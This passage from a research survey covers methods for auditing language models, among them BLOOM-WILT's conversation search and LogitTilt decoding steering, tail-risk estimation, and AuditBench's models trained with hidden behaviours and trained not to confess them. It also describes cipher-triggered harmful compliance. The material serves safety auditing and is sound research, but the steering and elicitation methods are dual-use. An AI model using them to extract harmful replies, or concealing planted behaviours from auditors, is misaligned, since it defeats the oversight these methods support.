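Bloom measures a behaviour that someone has already thought of. Anthropic offers a second tool, Petri, for open-ended exploration. Gupta and colleagues suggest finding behaviours with Petri first and then measuring them with Bloom.

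### Steering both sides of the conversation

Bloom doesn't use its failed conversations to improve later ones. *BLOOM-WILT* (Skapars and Manino, 2026) adds two kinds of search to Bloom's rollout stage and leaves the other three stages unchanged.

The first, G-PAIR, adapts PAIR to whole conversations. The auditing model plays each scenario several times. Before each new attempt, it sees some of the earlier transcripts and their scores, then writes a new strategy and opening message. Its later messages follow the strategy, so it can plan across turns, for example by keeping the first message harmless.

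The second, LogitTilt, changes how the target model picks the words of its reply. At each step the target model computes two sets of probabilities for the next token. One is its ordinary set. For the other, it also has a system prompt s that tells it to show the behaviour, and a short opening phrase π that makes a refusal less likely. LogitTilt samples token t with a probability proportional to

p(t | x, reply so far) · p(t | s, x, π, reply so far)^β

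where x is the conversation and β sets the strength of the steering. At β = 0 this is plain Bloom. A floor also rules out any token that the ordinary set makes too unlikely.

In this invented example, the behaviour is promoting the soup, β is 1 and the floor is 1%. The assistant has just written "Today I'd suggest the".

| Next word | Ordinary | Told to push soup | LogitTilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| salad | 60% | 1% | 15% |
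| pie | 34.9% | 1% | 9% |
| soup | 5% | 60% | 76% |
| bisque | 0.1% | 38% | ruled out |

"Soup" wins because it is likely under the instruction and not too unlikely without it.

#### The comparison at equal cost

Skapars and Manino compared the methods most fully on one behaviour, encouraging self-harm, with Qwen3.5-4B as the target model. They ran each method on 100 three-turn scenarios. For every row except the first, they allowed the computing time that plain Bloom needs for eight attempts per scenario. The last column shows the geometric mean of the probabilities that the unsteered model assigns to the tokens of its replies.

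| Method | What it searches | Average behaviour score | Token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bloom, one attempt | nothing | 23.5% | 26.8% |
| Plain Bloom, best of several | nothing | 51.0% | 27.5% |
| BEAST | a string added to the user's message | 31.7% | 28.0% |
| G-PAIR | the user's messages | 66.2% | 27.6% |
| LogitTilt | the target model's replies | 99.5% | 37.1% |
| WILT (G-PAIR and LogitTilt) | both | 100.0% | 40.0% |

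The scores are average ratings out of ten, written as percentages, so they aren't attack success rates. A score of 51% could mean that half the conversations were as bad as possible or that all of them were middling. For several of the methods, the judge also chose which attempt to keep, so its errors can inflate those scores. But when Claude Sonnet 4.6 rescored the transcripts, LogitTilt and WILT were still about 40 points ahead of everything else.

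LogitTilt's advantage comes from its system prompt, which is itself an input, so it doesn't show that searching outputs beats searching inputs. When Skapars and Manino applied BEAST, a beam search, to the replies instead of the user's messages, it scored 51.3%, no better than plain repetition. Sampling from the instructed model alone scored 99.0%, but its token probability was only 13.4%. The system prompt therefore produces the behaviour, and the mixing keeps the replies close to what the model might say without that prompt.

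The rise in token probability is also less reassuring than it looks, because multiplying two similar sets of probabilities favours whatever was already likely. If the instruction had no effect, a 60–40 choice between two words would still become 69–31 at β = 1. A reply made of likely words can also be of a kind that the model almost never gives.

Skapars and Manino measured this more directly by counting how many plain replies it takes to match one steered reply, given the same message. Across six combinations of model and behaviour, the count ranged from 11 to 898, with a median of 48.5. The highest count was for self-harm on Qwen3.5-4B. Political bias on the same model had a similar gap in scores to close but needed only 63 replies, so the scores do not reliably indicate how often a behaviour occurs.

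They then ran WILT on four models with roughly 3 to 4 billion parameters and eight behaviours, again with 100 scenarios each. The behaviours included racial bias, dangerous medical advice, strategic deception and, as a harmless control, bringing up goblins for no reason. WILT scored higher than plain Bloom in 30 of the 32 combinations of model and behaviour.

The models also compared differently under WILT. Plain Bloom made Qwen3.5-4B look more than 30 points safer than Llama-3.2-3B on three behaviours, but the two appeared equally unsafe on them under WILT. Skapars and Manino think WILT's comparison better reflects worst cases. Plain Bloom's may be a better guide to what ordinary users will encounter, since Qwen's worst replies took so many samples to appear.

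WILT can't audit a service that returns only text, because it needs the target model's next-token probabilities. It also gets little useful information when the target model refuses even under instruction, as Gemma-4-E4B sometimes did on self-harm. No method raised that model's self-harm score above 50%.

### When the input still matters

A steered reply shows that the target model could give a bad answer to a certain message. How often the failure happens in use depends on two things:

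P(failure) = sum over inputs x of p(x) · P(failure | x)

LogitTilt raises the second factor on purpose, and the auditing model's imagination stands in for the first.

The second factor is recoverable. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes sampling replies from a version of the target model that the researchers have steered to be unsafe, then reweighting them. If q is the steered model, then

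P(failure | x) = average over q's replies y of [ p(y|x) / q(y|x) if y is a failure, otherwise 0 ]

If 600 of 1,000 steered replies are failures and their average ratio is 0.001, the estimate is 0.6 × 0.001, or about one failure in 1,700 ordinary replies. Applying the same correction to WILT's replies would underestimate the failure rate, because WILT's floor excludes every reply that contains an unlikely token.

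#### Inputs that people really type

The first factor needs realistic inputs. Skapars and Manino acknowledge that Bloom's scenarios can be artificial, and that a capable model may notice it is being tested and behave better. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, which OpenAI released in June 2026, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues use anonymised conversations between users and an earlier model instead of invented scenarios. They cut each conversation off at a certain point and have the new model write the next reply. In tests on GPT-5 models, this method predicted error trends correctly 92% of the time, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*.

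Replaying real conversations through the target model is also prompt inversion by brute force. If an auditor keeps only the conversations that end in a failure, she has exact samples from the posterior over prompts. For a failure that occurs once in 1,000 conversations, replaying a million gives her about 1,000 examples, so she doesn't need an inverse model. If the failure occurs once in a billion, she would probably find no examples, and an inverse model trained on the same conversations would do no better, as with rare backdoor triggers.

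*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates such small probabilities in steps. Its method, RareTrap, samples prompts, keeps the fraction with the most extreme replies, samples more prompts near those, and repeats. If two steps each keep a tenth of the prompts, and 30 of 100 prompts then pass the final threshold, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.003. The paper tests GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ten open models, and reports estimates from as few as 200 replies.

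RareTrap's prompts, however, are nothing like what people type. RareTrap makes them by turning random numbers into tokens using the geometry of another model's vocabulary. Eshra and colleagues say their results don't estimate how often failures occur in deployment. The behaviours tested were also simple to score, namely very long replies and, on the open models, repetitive ones.

#### Repair

Steered transcripts can serve as training data for fixing a model or improving its monitor. But a developer also has to know which conversations the fix should apply to. The developer can't tell from a single bad reply whether a café's assistant promises refunds to everyone or only to people who mention a lawyer.

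In *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) search directly for categories of user query, described in ordinary language, that lead a model to break its developer's rules. A category such as "complaints that mention a lawyer" is broad enough to turn up in real use and specific enough to train on. The talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* describes preliminary work with a similar purpose at Transluce, which varies features of the inputs its investigators find to see how each feature affects the model's behaviour.

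The goal of some audits is to find the input. An auditor with a customer's screenshot wants to know what the customer typed, and one who suspects a backdoor wants to know the trigger. LogitTilt could make a tampered model write the planted sentence without helping the auditor find the trigger.

### Models with behaviours to hide

Training can also give a model a behaviour that no prompt explains, and the auditor must then work out what it is. Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to compare tools for this. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests or praising only Anthropic's researchers. Half the models learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers then trained all of them not to confess.

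An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses described the behaviour.

| Tools, in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Supplying the start of the reply, with a helper model | 51.6% |
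| Any one of these three without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The helper model writes many varied prompts for the tool and runs them all. Without the helper, the agent rarely used the tools well, and it never tried raw text continuation in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. A stronger agent might not need the help. Extra evidence could also mislead the agent. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them.

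Much of the best tools' success comes from how Sheshadri and colleagues trained the models. Raw text continuation reached 87% on one group of models trained on documents, which is unsurprising because the method prompts them to produce more of the kind of text they learned from. On models trained on conversations and given the stronger of two kinds of training against confession, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about 2 points.

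None of the tools was an inverse model. The closest one had the target model write the user's messages, much as Bullwinkel and colleagues did to find triggers. When the target was the model that praised Anthropic's researchers, it wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic. With this tool, the agent found the bias in 14 of 16 runs on a model trained on conversations, but it rarely found it with ordinary chat alone. The tool's success is a little surprising, because the training that planted the behaviour taught the model to predict only the assistant's side of each conversation.

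An inverse model would be hard to use at the start of an AuditBench audit because it needs an output to work from, and the agent doesn't yet know which outputs are suspicious. It could be more useful later. For example, if the agent found a reply with unusually strong praise, an inverse model trained on the target model's conversations could suggest who tends to receive such replies. Nobody seems to have tried this.

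*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest published score on AuditBench. Shenoy and colleagues gave nearly 600 copies of a model known behaviours, then trained a single add-on that makes each copy report its own behaviour. An agent with this add-on succeeded 59% of the time. They report 53% for the next-best tool, but Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for raw text continuation, so the lead may be only one percentage point.

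In another test, the add-on revealed what a model did but missed the input that caused it. Nine models had learned to answer harmful requests written in a cipher. For seven of them, at least one of five runs correctly reported that the model complied with harmful requests, but the add-on didn't mention the cipher. Shenoy and colleagues explain that the ciphers' names had appeared only in users' messages, which the models never learned to predict. An auditor would know about the harmful behavior but not how to trigger it, so a method that recovers inputs would be useful.

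### Beyond a single prompt

Most of the inverse models in earlier sections assume that one message leads to one reply. In a conversation with two user messages, x₁ and x₂, the posterior becomes

p(x₁, y₁, x₂ | y₂) ∝ p(x₁) · p(y₁ | x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁, y₁) · p(y₂ | x₁, y₁, x₂)

In a conversation with two user messages, the inverse model has to generate the target model's first reply, y₁, as well as both messages. When the auditor sends x₁, the target model may reply differently, and x₂ may no longer make sense. For example, x₂ might begin "You just told me you open on Mondays" when the target model said no such thing. A forward auditor avoids this problem by reading each reply before it writes the next message.

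*Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* is one of the few papers that directly compare forward search with inversion. Its inverse model learned from 140,000 conversations to predict the user's side from the target model's replies. Its forward method, EMBER, used reinforcement learning to train a model to talk to the target. The three tests measured how often the target withdrew a correct answer when the user objected, forgot a preference the user had stated earlier, and produced the harmful strings from AdvBench. The table averages the success rates over five target models.

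| Method | Withdraws a correct answer | Forgets a preference | Harmful strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted model, no training | 1.9% | 7.7% | 3.8% |
| Inverse model | 10.4% | 0.0% | 14.5% |
| EMBER, one message | 41.8% | 14.6% | 76.8% |
| EMBER, two messages | 38.7% | 19.3% | 35.0% |

The zero probably reflects a real limit. If a user mentions a nut allergy and later asks for a dessert, suggesting almond cake is a failure only because of the earlier message. The reply looks normal by itself, so it gives an inverse model almost no information to work from.

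The rest of the comparison is unfair to inversion. EMBER was trained separately for each of the three tasks, and for the first it was trained on the test cases themselves, whereas each target had one inverse model for all three tasks. The inverse models also had no reinforcement stage, which produced most of the improvement in Li and colleagues' investigator on the same strings. They did produce more varied prompts, while EMBER tended to settle on a single pattern, such as accusing the target model of contradicting itself. Inversion needed ten to a hundred times as much data from the target model, but an auditor with more than 100 behaviours to test could spread that data collection across them.

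When an agent uses tools, its context includes text that the user didn't write, and that text can cause a failure. For example, an agent may delete the wrong file because of a sentence on a web page it read earlier. An inverse model trained on chats would look for the cause in the user's message. Bloom can test such cases because its auditing model also writes the tool results, although a capable target may detect that a file system is invented.

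Reasoning creates a mathematical difficulty. Many current models write out a chain of reasoning r before they answer, so the probability of an answer is a sum over every chain:

p(y|x) = sum over r of p(r|x) · p(y | x, r)

Li and colleagues' investigators and GCG both need p(y|x), but nobody can compute this sum exactly. Suppose one reasoning chain in 50 leads the café's assistant to promise a refund. The true probability is 0.02, but an estimate from a single chain will usually be close to 0 and occasionally close to 1. An auditor can average over many chains, which takes many times the computation, but even that is impossible if the company hides its model's reasoning. Methods that score only the final reply avoid the sum, as Limbach and colleagues did when they attacked a commercial reasoning model, but without p(y|x) they can't give partial credit to prompts that nearly work.

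No work published in 2026 appears to train an inverse model on whole conversations that include tool results or hidden reasoning. The attacks described in earlier sections on commercial models, from GPT-4o to GLM-5.3-Flash, all used prompts written for a single exchange.
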